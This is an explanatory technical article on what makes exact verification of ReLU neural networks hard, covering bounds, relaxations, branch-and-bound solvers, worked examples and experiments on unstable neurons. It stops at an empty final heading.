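# What makes exact neural network verification easy or hard in practice: unstable neurons and the other sources of difficulty

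## What a verification query asks and how exact solvers answer it

Neural network verification uses mathematical proof to establish how a trained neural network behaves on a whole region of inputs. It ends with either a proof that the network never fails in that region or a concrete input on which it does. Testing checks one input at a time, so the network may still fail on an untested input, however many others pass. Bunel, Lu and colleagues (2020), in *Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification*, trace the idea to a 2001 method for networks with a single hidden layer, and note that solvers reached non-trivial networks only around 2017. Since 2020, an annual competition, VNN-COMP, has compared solvers by running them all on the same problems and on rented machines of equal cost. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural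 Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, describe the latest round, which had thirteen solvers.

### The network and the query

A ReLU network consists of layers of neurons. Each neuron computes a pre-activation z, which is a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs plus a constant. It then applies the ReLU (rectified linear unit), the function max(0, z). The last layer omits the ReLU. In a classifier, this layer produces one score per class, and the class with the highest score is the prediction.

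A ReLU has two phases. It is active when it passes z through unchanged and inactive when it outputs zero, and it is linear in either phase. Exact verification is hard because some neurons change phase within the input region. If none did, the whole network would be linear there, and a routine optimisation would settle any question about its outputs.

A query consists of a network, an input region and a property that the outputs should have for every input in the region. In ACAS Xu, the field's oldest standard benchmark, 45 small networks advise aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision, and ten properties specify the advice they should give in certain ranges of positions and speeds. Most queries, though, concern local robustness. Their region contains every image whose pixel values each differ by at most a perturbation radius ε from those of a correctly classified image x₀, and the property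 is that the correct class keeps the highest score throughout the region. Such a region is called a ball in the ℓ∞ norm, although its shape is a box. For the small colour photographs of the CIFAR-10 dataset, which have 3,072 input values each, common radii are 2/255 and 8/255, or two and eight steps on the usual 0-to-255 brightness scale.

Bunel and colleagues reduce all such properties to one form by appending layers that give the network a single output, which is positive exactly when the property holds. For robustness, this output is the correct class's score minus the highest rival score. The query is then whether the smallest output over the region, called the margin, is above zero. If so, the query is safe. Otherwise it is unsafe, and any input in the region with an output of zero or less is a counterexample. Solvers search for a counterexample, so they report a safe query as UNSAT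 (unsatisfiable) and an unsafe one as SAT.

A complete verifier always reaches one of these two answers if it has enough time. An incomplete verifier computes only a lower bound on the margin. If that bound is positive, the query is safe; otherwise, the query stays open. *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* (Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake, 2017) points out that in practice a complete verifier with a time limit also leaves some queries open, though a longer limit lets it answer more of them. A run that reaches the limit without an answer is a timeout, and it doesn't show whether the query was safe.

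### Bounds, relaxation and splitting

Exact solvers differ a good deal in construction, but nearly all of them perform the same three steps.

**Computing bounds.** The solver first works out, for every neuron, a lower bound l and an upper bound u on the pre-activation over the input region. The cheapest way is interval arithmetic. To find the largest value a weighted sum can take, use the upper bound of each input that has a positive weight and the lower bound of each input that has a negative one; for the smallest value, do the reverse. If W⁺ and W⁻ hold the positive and negative weights of a layer and c its constants, then

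l_new = W⁺ l + W⁻ u + c  and  u_new = W⁺ u + W⁻ l + c.

Applying the ReLU to both numbers gives the range of the neurons' outputs, and the next layer starts from there. Li, Xie and Li (2020) estimate in *SoK*, a survey of certified robustness, that computing these ranges takes four matrix-vector products per layer, about as much computation as running the network itself. The ranges are loose because the formula treats a neuron's inputs as if they varied independently.

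Linear programming (minimising a linear function under linear inequalities) gives tighter bounds because it can take all earlier layers into account at once, but it is much slower. Li and colleagues report that a verifier which bounds every layer this way needs several hours to several days per image on a typical CIFAR-10 network. Tjeng and colleagues therefore start with intervals and use linear programming only for neurons whose sign is still undetermined. On one handwritten-digit classifier, this cut the average time for computing bounds from 7.66 to 3.44 seconds.

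Over the whole region, a neuron with bounds l and u is active if l ≥ 0 and inactive if u ≤ 0. In both cases the neuron is stable, and the solver can treat it as linear. If l < 0 < u, the neuron is unstable, meaning the bounds don't determine its phase. This label depends on the computed bounds, so a looser bounding method can mark a neuron as unstable even though its phase never changes.

**Relaxing the unstable neurons.** For an unstable neuron the solver replaces the bent graph of the ReLU by a convex set that contains it. Ehlers (2017), in *Formal Verification of Piece-Wise Linear Feed-Forward Neural Networks*, introduced the standard choice. With y for the neuron's output, it consists of three inequalities:

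y ≥ 0,  y ≥ z,  y ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l).

Together these constraints describe a triangle with corners (l, 0), (0, 0) and (u, u), the smallest convex set that contains the ReLU's graph on that interval. Every constraint on the network is now linear, so a linear program can minimise the output. The relaxation allows every input-output pair of the real network and some others, so this minimum is never above the true margin. If it is positive, the query is safe.

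Many current verifiers avoid even this linear program. They keep the slanted upper side of the triangle and replace the two lower sides with a single line y ≥ αz, whose slope α the verifier tunes between 0 and 1 (*Counterexample Guided Branching via Directional Relaxation Analysis in Complete Neural Network Verification*, 2026). With one line above and one below, the verifier can carry the bounds through the layers by matrix operations alone, a procedure called linear bound propagation.

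If the lower bound is not positive and the solver has found no counterexample, it picks an unstable neuron and splits the query into two subproblems, one with z ≥ 0 and one with z ≤ 0. The neuron is linear in each subproblem, so it contributes no relaxation error. The solver then recomputes the bounds, which may stabilise more neurons. The original query is unsafe exactly when at least one subproblem is, which *Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation* (2026) states as the basis of the method. The solver splits any subproblem that remains open, building a search tree with one node per subproblem. Once every neuron in a node has a fixed phase, a linear program gives the exact answer for that node, so the procedure must end. However, with k unstable neurons the tree can have up to 2ᵏ leaves. Some solvers instead split the input region in two along one coordinate, which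 works well when there are few inputs.

The competition gives a rough idea of how much splitting contributes. One entrant, SuperSimple, searches for counterexamples and computes relaxed bounds, but never splits. Ladner and colleagues report that it answered 1,551 of the 3,373 queries in the main track, proving 544 safe. The winner, α,β-CROWN, answered 3,164 and proved 1,982 safe. Part of the gap arises because SuperSimple took part in only 17 of the 24 benchmarks.

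### Three families of solver

*Mixed-integer programming.* A mixed-integer program is a linear program in which some variables must be whole numbers. Tjeng and colleagues give each unstable neuron a variable d that is either 0 or 1 and write the ReLU as y ≥ 0, y ≥ z, y ≤ u·d and y ≤ z − l(1 − d). Setting d = 0 forces y = 0, and d = 1 forces y = z. If d may take any value between 0 and 1, the two upper limits on y meet at d = (z − l)/(u − l), which gives the triangle relaxation. A general-purpose solver such as Gurobi therefore starts from this relaxation and splits by fixing values of d. Stable neurons need no d, which helped the method handle networks with more than 100,000 ReLUs.

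A satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solver couples a search over true-or-false choices with a procedure that checks numerical constraints. In Ehlers's solver, Planet, the choices are the phases. Before each new choice, Planet uses a linear program to check whether the relaxed network, with the phases fixed so far, still admits a counterexample. If it does not, Planet discards every completion of that partial assignment and stores a conflict clause, a record of which phases cannot occur together, so that the search never revisits the combination. Reluplex, which Guy Katz and colleagues published in the same year, lets a candidate solution violate some ReLU constraints, repairs them one at a time, and splits only the ReLUs that need repair too often. NeuralSAT, which placed fourth in the main track in 2026, also uses the SMT approach and learns conflict clauses similar to Planet's.

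*Branch and bound* solvers explicitly treat the query as a minimisation. They keep a list of subproblems with a lower bound for each, delete a subproblem when its bound rises above zero, and stop as soon as some evaluated input gives an output of zero or less. The designer has to choose how to compute the bounds, which neuron to split and which subproblem to take next. Bunel and colleagues showed that Reluplex and Planet are special cases of this scheme, so the solver families overlap. *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (2026) describes phase splitting combined with bound propagation as the basis of most modern verifiers. α,β-CROWN runs linear bound propagation on graphics processors and includes the constraints from each split when computing the bounds. For smaller networks it can also pass the problem to a mixed-integer solver.

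### An example with two neurons

Bunel and colleagues use a network small enough to verify by hand. It has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each between −2 and 2, two hidden neurons

a = ReLU(x₁ + x₂)  and  b = ReLU(−x₁ − x₂),

and the output y = −a − b. The task is to prove that y > −5. Write s for x₁ + x₂. Since one of the two neurons always outputs zero, y equals −|s|, and its smallest value is −4, at the inputs (2, 2) and (−2, −2). The query is safe with a margin of 1. A solver has to reach the same conclusion from bounds.

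Interval arithmetic puts both pre-activations, s and −s, between −4 and 4, so both neurons are unstable. Each output then lies between 0 and 4, which gives y a lower bound of −8, too low to prove anything. No input brings y near −8, because s would have to be 4 and −4 at once. Interval arithmetic misses this because it bounds a and b separately, ignoring the link between them.

Splitting once, on whether a is active, fixes this. If a is active, then s ≥ 0, so −s ≤ 0 and b outputs zero, which leaves y = −a ≥ −4. If a is inactive, it outputs zero and y = −b ≥ −4. Both bounds are above −5, which completes the proof. One split is enough only if the solver applies the constraint s ≥ 0 to the pre-activation of b. A solver that narrowed only the range of a, and recomputed b from the original ranges of x₁ and x₂, would still have a lower bound of −8 in the active half and would need to continue.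 Halving the input box instead takes three splits, because a cut along x₁ raises the bound only to −6 and both halves then need a cut along x₂.

With the triangle relaxation no split is necessary. Setting l = −4 and u = 4 in the third inequality gives

a ≤ (s + 4)/2  and  b ≤ (4 − s)/2.

Adding the two inequalities cancels s and gives a + b ≤ 4, so y ≥ −4. (The article prints −3, but the inequalities give −4, and the input (2, 2) attains it.) The relaxation is still inexact for the individual neurons, since at s = 0 it allows a to be as large as 2 when the true value is 0. The bound on y is exact because the slanted sides of the two triangles preserve the fact that a and b depend on the same sum. Reluplex's relaxation replaces the slanted sides with flat upper limits, a ≤ 4 and b ≤ 4, so the bound falls back to −8.

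So the same query can be hard for one bounding method and immediate for another, and its difficulty can only be stated relative to a solver. Tighter bounds take longer to compute at every node, so the tightest are not always the best choice. On twenty ACAS Xu queries, Bunel and colleagues measured an average of 1.5 milliseconds per node for Planet and 1.81 seconds for a branch-and-bound method of their own that rebuilt all bounds after each split. The slower method needed far fewer nodes and performed much better overall. But on larger image networks, a related method that also recomputed every bound by linear programming failed to solve any of the simple queries within 100 seconds.

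Deciding whether a query is safe is NP-hard, so no known algorithm avoids exponential time in the worst case. But measured run times differ by orders of magnitude, even for networks of the same size. Ladner and colleagues report that on the ACAS Xu networks, which all have 300 neurons, the solver nnenum proved one query safe in 0.01 seconds and took 77.5 seconds on another.

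## How an undetermined neuron adds work

A stable neuron adds almost no work for a solver because it is linear and merges into the weighted sums around it. An unstable neuron adds a binary variable or a possible split. Its triangle relaxation also loosens the bound on the output until the solver fixes the neuron's phase.

### The size of the error

With pre-activation bounds l and u, the slanted upper side of the triangle has height u(z − l)/(u − l) at pre-activation z. At z = 0 the ReLU outputs zero, so the gap between the two is

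h = −ul/(u − l).

The gap between the ReLU and the line bounding it from above is widest at an input of 0 and shrinks linearly to zero at the input bounds l and u. The triangle between them has base |l| and height u, so its area is |l|u/2.

A neuron with bounds (−1, 1) has a gap of 0.5 and an area of 0.5. With bounds (−0.1, 1), the gap is about 0.09 and the area is 0.05. Both count as one unstable neuron, despite this difference. The formula can also be written 1/h = 1/|l| + 1/u, so h is between 0.5 and 1 times the smaller of |l| and u. A neuron whose range barely crosses zero therefore has a small gap, however far the range extends on the other side.

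An experiment by Tjeng and colleagues suggests how much the tightness of the bounds matters. Their encoding of the ReLU uses the computed bounds l and u. For comparison, they replaced l and u with −M and M, where M is the larger of |l| and u, as several earlier verifiers had done. This turns (−0.1, 1) into (−1, 1), for example. On a handwritten-digit classifier, the mean number of search nodes rose from 1.91 to 1,279, and 3% of the queries timed out, whereas none had with the original bounds. Part of the rise presumably came from later layers, because the solver computes their bounds from the same encoding.

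How much a gap loosens the output's lower bound also depends on the neuron's influence on the output. Linear bound propagation works backwards from the output and reaches each neuron with some coefficient a. As Ferrari, Müller and colleagues (2022) explain in *Complete Verification via Multi-Neuron Relaxation Guided Branch-and-Bound*, the verifier substitutes the lower line αz if a is positive and the upper line, which has constant term h, if a is negative. In the second case, the constant in the output's lower bound drops by |a|h. A neuron with a wide gap loosens the bound only slightly if its coefficient is near zero.

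Solvers use this to choose which neuron to split. The rule introduced by Bunel and colleagues scores each undetermined neuron by estimating how much splitting it would raise the bound, then picks the neuron with the highest score. *Clip-and-Verify* (Zhou, Chavez and colleagues, 2025) uses one part of that score, which is h multiplied by the coefficient's absolute value when the coefficient is negative, and zero otherwise.

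Even this can mislead, because h is the gap at z = 0 and the relaxed network may reach its minimum elsewhere. *Counterexample Guided Branching via Directional Relaxation Analysis in Complete Neural Network Verification* gives the example of two neurons with equal weight in the output and bounds (−2, 18) and (−4, 4). Their triangle areas are 18 and 8. But if the relaxed minimum lies where their pre-activations are 8 and 0, the gaps are 1.0 and 2.0, and splitting the narrower neuron removes twice as much error.

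### Instability depends on the bounding method

Later layers inherit these errors, as a very small network shows. It has one input x between −4 and 4, two neurons in the first layer,

p = ReLU(x)  and  q = ReLU(x − 2),

and one neuron in the second, r = ReLU(p − 2q − k), where k is a constant. As x increases, p − 2q stays at 0 until x = 0, climbs to 2 at x = 2 and returns to 0 at x = 4. Its true maximum is 2.

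Interval arithmetic lets p be 4 while q is 0, and so arrives at a maximum of 4. A linear program with triangle relaxations does better, but at x = 2 it still allows p to be 3 when the true value is 2, so its maximum is 3. Whether r counts as unstable then depends on k and on the method:

| Bounding method | Maximum of p − 2q | k = 1.5 | k = 2.5 | k = 3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interval arithmetic | 4 | unstable | unstable | unstable |
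| Linear program | 3 | unstable | unstable | inactive |
| Exact range | 2 | unstable | inactive | inactive |

With k = 2.5, no input activates r. But the linear program computes bounds of −4.5 and 0.5 for it, so r gets its own triangle, and the relaxed network can give it an output as high as 0.5. The error at p has therefore led to an unstable neuron and a second error in the next layer.

Linear bound propagation usually gives bounds between those of intervals and linear programs. Here its bound depends on the slope α chosen for the lower line of q. With α = 1/4 it matches the linear program's 3, with α = 0 it gives 4, and with α = 1 it gives 12, which is worse than intervals. The usual ranking, in which intervals leave the most neurons unstable, bound propagation fewer and linear programs fewest, is guaranteed only if each method keeps any tighter bounds already found by a method that needs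 less computation.

The methods agree in the first layer. Tjeng and colleagues point out that intervals are provably optimal there because the inputs vary independently. A first-layer neuron that intervals mark as unstable therefore does change phase somewhere in the box. Neurons wrongly marked as unstable first appear in the second layer.

A solver could find the truly undetermined neurons by computing the exact minimum and maximum of every pre-activation. Zhou and colleagues formulate this as a mixed-integer program with the neuron's pre-activation in place of the network's output. This requires solving two optimisation problems per neuron, and for a neuron in a late layer each can be about as hard as the original query. In practice, the set of neurons a solver treats as undetermined is larger than the true set, and nobody measures by how much.

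The choice of bounds can greatly affect the search for the same query. In another experiment, Tjeng and colleagues kept the network, images and property the same but computed the bounds over all valid images, applying the limit on the perturbation only afterwards. The mean number of search nodes rose from 1.91 to 650, and the mean time to solve the mixed-integer program rose from 0.08 to 56 seconds.

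### The ceiling of 2^U

If the initial bounds leave U neurons unstable, there are 2^U ways to fix their phases. Each way produces a linear program, so any query can be answered by solving at most 2^U linear programs. *Learning to Split* (2025) gives the limit as 2^N for a network with N ReLUs, but U can replace N because the phases of stable neurons are already fixed. Each neuron that a tighter bounding method stabilises halves the limit.

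Actual searches can require far fewer linear programs than the worst case. The digit classifier in Tjeng and colleagues' experiments has 4,804 ReLUs, of which about 121 were unstable for an average image. A query with 121 unstable neurons could require up to roughly 2.7 × 10³⁶ linear programs, but the mean number of nodes in the searches was 1.91 and the median was zero.

This is possible because the solver rarely has to fix every phase. If the relaxation at the root gives a positive bound, the search ends without splitting. A positive bound at a later node settles every completion of that node at once, which is 2¹¹¹ combinations when 10 of 121 phases are fixed. Other combinations are impossible, such as p inactive with q active in the small network above. If the query is unsafe, the search ends as soon as the solver finds one counterexample.

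The number of splits needed along a path matters more directly than U. As a rough model, suppose the bound at the root falls short of zero by D and each split raises it by about δ. A path then needs about D/δ splits, and the tree has about 2^(D/δ) leaves, however many other neurons are unstable. U has an indirect effect because, with many unstable neurons, the shortfall is spread over many small errors, and removing one of them raises the bound only a little. Ferrari and colleagues give this as the reason branch and bound loses its effectiveness on larger networks. To address it, they relax several neurons jointly, which lowers D before any splitting begins.

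Some papers present the same quantity as a lower bound. Zhou and colleagues observe that there are at most 2^U activation patterns, and conclude that an exact verifier which distinguishes phases faces Ω(2^U) subproblems in the worst case. Ω(2^U) means at least a fixed fraction of 2^U, once U is large enough. Gokavarapu, Gadde and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Learning Under Distribution Shift*, similarly go from a search tree that "may have" 2^s leaves, where s is the number of neurons that need splitting, to a running time with a factor of Ω(2^s). But a limit on how many patterns can exist doesn't imply that a solver must visit a fixed fraction of them. It supports only an upper bound, O(2^U), which means at most a fixed multiple of 2^U.

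Justifying Ω(2^U) requires a family of queries, with U growing, on which the solver does that much work. Gokavarapu and colleagues try to construct one from a sawtooth-shaped function with 2^s linear pieces. They argue that a verifier that has inspected fewer than half the pieces could be wrong, because an uninspected piece could be raised above the threshold. But their proof changes the threshold instead, which moves all the pieces together, including the inspected ones, so the argument fails. Even if it worked, it would apply only to verifiers that inspect pieces one at a time, whereas a single bound can cover many. Gokavarapu and colleagues also note that the theorem is not about typical queries.

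Solvers that split phases and relax each neuron separately do need exponential work on some families of problems. One such family can be adapted from integer programming. Take an odd number n of inputs between 0 and 1, and let the output be the sum of two parts. The first part adds up each input's distance to the nearer of 0 and 1, and the second is the distance between the inputs' total and n/2. The output is always at least 1/2, because n/2 is not a whole number and inputs that are all 0 or 1 cannot add up to it. The property "output above zero" therefore holds with a margin of at least 1/2.

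An input's distance to the nearer end is xᵢ − 2·ReLU(xᵢ − 1/2), which uses one unstable neuron. Until the solver splits that neuron, its triangle relaxation allows the distance to be zero for any xᵢ. If fewer than half of these n neurons have a fixed phase, the relaxation therefore allows an output of zero for some inputs that total n/2, and the solver cannot close the node. Every path needs at least (n + 1)/2 splits, so the tree has at least 2^((n+1)/2) leaves. The network has n + 2 unstable neurons, two of them for the second part of the output. This proves exponential growth, with an exponent of about U/2, for one kind of solver on one artificial family. A solver that used the fact that n is odd would need no search. It is safer to say, as *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (2025) does, that the number of subproblems "can grow exponentially in the worst case".

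### How one split stabilises other neurons

Splitting one neuron often fixes the phase of others too. In the small network with k = 2.5, the linear program leaves p, q and r all unstable. Splitting p gives two cases. When x ≤ 0, p and q both output zero and the pre-activation of r is −2.5, so all three neurons have a known phase. When x ≥ 0, p equals x exactly, and the linear program finds that the true maximum of p − 2q is 2, so r is inactive here too. After this one split, the search doesn't need to split r in either case, even though r is in a later layer.

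The solver gains this only if it recomputes the bounds inside each subproblem, which is slow. For a network with hidden layers of 4,096, 2,048 and 100 neurons, of which 800 to 1,600 are unstable, Zhou and colleagues put a full pass of bound propagation at 10 seconds per subproblem. Fast verifiers therefore tend to compute the bounds of hidden neurons once, at the root, and afterwards refine only the bound on the output. As a result, they still treat neurons that a split has indirectly stabilised as unstable.

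Clip-and-Verify, an extension of α,β-CROWN, recovers part of this information with little computation. For each unstable neuron, the first pass of bound propagation yields two linear functions of the input, one below the neuron's pre-activation z and one above it. If a split then imposes z ≤ 0, every remaining input must also make the lower function at most zero, which is a linear constraint on the input. "Relaxed clipping" shrinks the input box to the smallest box that still contains all inputs satisfying such a constraint, then re-evaluates the stored linear functions on it. This takes about 0.3 seconds for the network just mentioned. "Complete clipping" keeps the original box and optimises the bounds of selected neurons directly under the constraints. With a single constraint, this reduces to a one-variable problem that the verifier solves exactly by sorting.

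Zhou and colleagues work through an example with two inputs, x₁ between −1 and 2 and x₂ between −2 and 1, and two neurons in the same layer:

z₁ = x₁ − 7x₂ + 6  and  z₂ = 5x₁ − x₂ − 7.

The output is ReLU(z₁) − ReLU(z₂), and the task is to show that it is never negative. The initial bounds are (−2, 22) for z₁ and (−13, 5) for z₂, so both neurons are unstable, and the first lower bound on the output is about −3.17. When z₁ ≤ 0, we have 7x₂ ≥ x₁ + 6. Since x₁ ≥ −1 and x₂ ≤ 1, it follows that x₂ ≥ 5/7 and x₁ ≤ 1. On this smaller box the upper bound of z₂ falls from 5 to about −2.71, and complete clipping gives the exact value, −3. Both bounds are negative, so z₂ is inactive. With complete clipping the output bound becomes zero, which finishes this half of the proof. A solver that kept the old bounds for z₂ would still have a negative bound on the output and would have to split again.

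Zhou and colleagues added clipping to β-CROWN, the branch-and-bound method underlying α,β-CROWN, and tested it on a CIFAR-10 network trained on adversarial examples, with ε = 2/255. Clipping cut the average number of subproblems per verified image from 12,621 to 1,037 and the average time from 5.26 to 1.35 seconds. Both versions verified 45.5% of the images. On a CIFAR-100 benchmark from the competition, subproblems fell from 1,536 to 153 and the share of queries verified rose from 59.5% to 63%. These counts do not measure how far U itself fell, because clipping stabilises some neurons and also narrows the triangles of others that remain unstable.

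Reducing the number of subproblems does not always save time, because clipping neurons also takes time. On another CIFAR-10 network, β-CROWN without clipping visited 6,109 subproblems on average and took 4.20 seconds. Clipping 20 selected neurons per layer reduced the average to 4,462 subproblems, took almost the same time, and verified two more images. Clipping every unstable neuron reduced the average to 1,882 subproblems but increased the time to 8.23 seconds.

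Which neurons the verifier chooses also matters, and the size of the triangle is a poor guide. On a Tiny ImageNet benchmark, the verifier visited 381 subproblems on average when it chose 20 neurons per layer at random. Ranking neurons by −ul, which is twice the triangle's area, reduced the average only to 370, while the score that multiplies h by the neuron's coefficient in the output reduced it to 342.

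Clipping also works when the solver splits the input region, with the constraint coming from the output. The property holds wherever the linear lower bound on the output is positive, so the solver can cut that part of the region away. On lsnc, a benchmark of neural controllers, complete clipping reduced the number of subproblems by 96%, from 142 million to 5.3 million, but reduced the total time by only about a quarter, from 115 to 84 seconds. On nn4sys, whose networks stand in for components of computer systems, it halved the number of subproblems but raised the time from 1,581 to 2,846 seconds. Relaxed clipping removed fewer subproblems but cut the time to 1,194 seconds.

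## How well the number of unstable neurons predicts run time

If each unstable neuron can double the search, the number of unstable neurons should predict how long a query takes. Tjeng and colleagues reported early evidence that it does. They tested two networks with the same architecture and 4,804 ReLUs each, one of them the digit classifier from the previous section. At a perturbation radius of 0.1, on a brightness scale from 0 to 1, verifying an image took an average of 3.52 seconds for one network and 135.74 seconds for the other. The networks are the same size, but an average image left about 121 neurons unstable in the faster one and 546 in the slower one, which might explain the difference.

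The network that was faster to verify came from certified training, which minimises a provable upper bound on the worst-case loss over the region. The slower one came from adversarial training, which fits the network to perturbed images found by an attack. Certified training lowers the number of unstable neurons, but it also changes the weights in other ways that could make verification easier, so this pair alone can't show that the number of unstable neurons caused the difference in run time.

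### Eleven networks compared

Tjeng and colleagues verified eleven networks, nine for digits and two for the small photographs of CIFAR-10. Some are convolutional, meaning they apply the same small set of weights at every position in the image. The residual network also has shortcuts that carry values past some of its layers. "LP" and "SDP" stand for linear and semidefinite programming, the two methods certified training used to compute its bound. The table lists the networks by number of unstable neurons, and all figures after the number of ReLUs are averages per image.

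| Network | Training | ε | ReLUs | Unstable | Labels eliminated | Nodes | Time (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, two hidden layers | adversarial | 0.1 | 400 | 55 | 4.8 | 87 | 3.7 |
| Digits, small convolutional | certified (LP) | 0.2 | 4,804 | 116 | 5.8 | 16 | 7.3 |
| Digits, small convolutional | certified (LP) | 0.1 | 4,804 | 121 | 6.6 | 1.9 | 3.5 |
| Digits, small convolutional | certified (LP) | 0.3 | 4,804 | 151 | 4.6 | 32 | 5.1 |
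| Digits, small convolutional | certified (LP) | 0.4 | 4,804 | 173 | 2.7 | 57 | 5.1 |
| Digits, one hidden layer | certified (SDP) | 0.1 | 500 | 298 | 0.0 | 4,641 | 312.4 |
| Digits, large convolutional | certified (LP) | 0.1 | 48,064 | 312 | 6.9 | 8.2 | 46.3 |
| Photographs, small convolutional | certified (LP) | 2/255 | 6,244 | 371 | 7.1 | 196 | 22.4 |
| Digits, small convolutional | adversarial | 0.1 | 4,804 | 546 | 3.1 | 750 | 135.7 |
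| Digits, large convolutional | certified (LP) | 0.3 | 48,064 | 576 | 5.4 | 306 | 98.8 |
| Photographs, residual | certified (LP) | 8/255 | 107,496 | 1,906 | 6.9 | 41 | 15.2 |

The solver eliminates a label when the upper bound on its score lies below the lower bound on another label's score, because the eliminated label then cannot have the highest score. With ten classes, it can eliminate at most nine labels. The number eliminated therefore indicates how tight the bounds remain at the output.

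Tjeng and colleagues conclude that solve times correlate more closely with the numbers of unstable neurons and remaining labels than with the total number of ReLUs. The table supports this for unstable neurons, whose number has a rank correlation of 0.67 with mean time, compared with 0.25 for the total number of ReLUs. A rank correlation of 1 means that the two orderings agree, and 0 means that they are unrelated. But eleven averages are limited evidence, and they don't show whether images with more unstable neurons take longer within one network.

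Some exceptions are large. The SDP-trained network and the large convolutional network at ε = 0.1 have similar numbers of unstable neurons, 298 and 312, but the solver needed an average of 4,641 nodes for the SDP-trained network and 8 for the convolutional one. Its mean time of 312 seconds on the SDP-trained network is also an underestimate, because 16.45% of the images reached the 1,200-second limit. The two networks also differ in how many labels the bounds eliminated, almost none for the SDP-trained network and about seven for the convolutional one. The residual network is an exception in the opposite direction. It has by far the most unstable neurons but took only 15 seconds and 41 nodes.

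How hard the SDP-trained network is to verify depends on the method. The network was trained to suit verification by semidefinite programming, and a verifier based on that technique proved 372 images safe on which the mixed-integer solver timed out. The difficulty also depends on the weights. When Tjeng and colleagues set the smallest 90% of hidden-layer weights and the smallest 25% of output-layer weights to zero, the mean time fell from 312 to 22 seconds and the share of timeouts fell to 0.79%. They had expected this to help by making the mixed-integer program smaller and numerically better behaved. The network still had 500 neurons, but they didn't report how many remained unstable.

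Mean time is also an imperfect measure of search because it includes the time spent computing bounds beforehand. For the small certified network at ε = 0.1, computing bounds took nearly all of the 3.52 seconds. The unstable count has a rank correlation of only 0.41 with the mean number of nodes, but the two match more closely when the architecture stays the same. Ranking the five small convolutional digit networks by unstable count gives the same order as ranking them by nodes, except that the networks with 116 and 121 unstable neurons are swapped.

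The number of unstable neurons can help to rank networks, but using it as an exponent gives a useless estimate of the size of the search. As the previous section described, searches on the faster of the first two networks stay far below their ceiling of 2¹²¹. The slower network's ceiling is 2⁵⁴⁶, about 10¹²⁸ times higher, but its mean number of nodes is only about 400 times higher. Its median is still zero, so at least half of its images needed no search.

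### Adding unstable neurons without changing the function

A cleaner test would raise the number of unstable neurons and change nothing else. *Destabilizing Neurons to Generate Challenging Neural Network Verification Benchmarks* (Li and Nguyen, 2025) comes close with ReluSplitter, a tool that rewrites a network so that it has more unstable neurons but still computes exactly the same function.

The tool takes a neuron that is active over the whole region, with a pre-activation z between l and u, and picks a number τ between these bounds. It replaces the neuron with two new ones,

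a = ReLU(z − τ)  and  b = ReLU(τ − z),

and adds a third in an extra layer, which outputs ReLU(a − b + τ). If z ≥ τ, then a = z − τ and b = 0. If z < τ, then a = 0 and b = τ − z. In both cases a − b + τ equals z, so the third neuron outputs what the original did. But a and b both change phase at z = τ, so both are unstable. (The tool also scales a and b by positive factors and divides them out again in the next layer.)

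In Li and Nguyen's worked example, z lies between 3 and 7 and τ is 4.5. The pre-activation of a ranges from −1.5 to 2.5, and that of b from −2.5 to 1.5. Both neurons are unstable, so the small network around them now has four unstable neurons instead of two, and the limit on phase combinations rises from 4 to 16. The rewriting also introduces relaxation error where there was none. Each new neuron has a gap h of about 0.94, so at z = 4.5 the relaxed network allows a − b + τ to take any value from 3.56 to 5.44.

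The rewritten network is also larger, and size alone could slow a solver. As a control, Li and Nguyen made a second version with the same extra neurons and layer. In this version, they replaced each original neuron with two scaled copies that are active whenever the original is, so a stable neuron gives two stable copies.

They used four competition benchmarks: ACAS Xu, a set of fully connected digit classifiers called MNIST FC, and two sets of convolutional networks, Oval21 and SRI ResNet. They kept only queries that the verifiers could solve within 60 seconds for ACAS Xu and 120 seconds for the rest. They then rewrote the first ReLU layer, tripled the time limit, and took the median of five runs. The table gives the extra run time as a multiple of the original, so 1 means the query took twice as long.

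| Benchmark (queries) | Verifier | Control, mean | Destabilised, mean | Destabilised, median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu (156) | α,β-CROWN | −0.07 | −0.02 | 0.00 |
| | Marabou | 0.25 | 1.84 | 0.42 |
| | NeuralSAT | 0.13 | 0.85 | 0.19 |
| | nnenum | 0.10 | 0.41 | 0.15 |
| MNIST FC (41) | α,β-CROWN | 0.07 | 11.61 | 0.10 |
| | Marabou | −0.23 | 5.59 | 0.72 |
| | NeuralSAT | 0.11 | 5.39 | 0.29 |
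| | nnenum | 0.58 | 6.49 | 3.73 |
| Oval21 (86) | α,β-CROWN | 0.12 | 1.99 | 0.87 |
| | NeuralSAT | 0.11 | 8.83 | 1.63 |
| SRI ResNet (67) | α,β-CROWN | 3.05 | 6.23 | 0.06 |
| | NeuralSAT | 0.07 | 3.94 | 0.88 |

Destabilising neurons slowed every verifier on every benchmark except α,β-CROWN on ACAS Xu. This may be because the ACAS Xu networks have only five inputs, so a solver can split the input region instead of the neurons. The true slowdowns are probably larger than the table shows, because the time limit cuts off the longest runs. Li and Nguyen took 55 rewritten queries from Oval21 and SRI ResNet that had timed out and reran them with a 20-minute limit. Only seven were solved, although the original versions had all taken less than two minutes.

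Most medians are far below the means, so a minority of queries accounts for most of the slowdown. Li and Nguyen attribute this to the many trivial queries in their selection, where most of the run time goes to loading the software and the network. Such queries can also stay easy because their first relaxed bound is far enough above zero that some extra error doesn't make it negative.

This is stronger evidence than a comparison between trained networks with different unstable counts, which also differ in their weights, accuracy and margins. Here the function, the region and the property are identical, and therefore so is the margin. The control accounts for the larger size, so the added time can only come from the way the network is written.

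The control works less well for convolutional networks because the tool rewrites whole filters. Each filter produces many neurons, some of which may already be unstable. The control turns each unstable neuron into two unstable copies, although Li and Nguyen describe it as adding no instability. This may be part of why the control slowed α,β-CROWN so much on SRI ResNet, so the difference between the two versions could understate the effect of instability.

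The experiment also cannot separate the effect of the number of unstable neurons from that of the size of their errors. ReluSplitter picks τ at random between l and u, and the resulting error is (u − τ)(τ − l)/(u − l). Each split adds two unstable neurons, but their error is almost zero when τ is close to either bound and largest when τ is in the middle. Li and Nguyen don't report slowdowns by the choice of τ. They show that instability can make an easy query hard, but not how much of the difference between ordinary queries it explains.

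### Measuring other sources of difficulty

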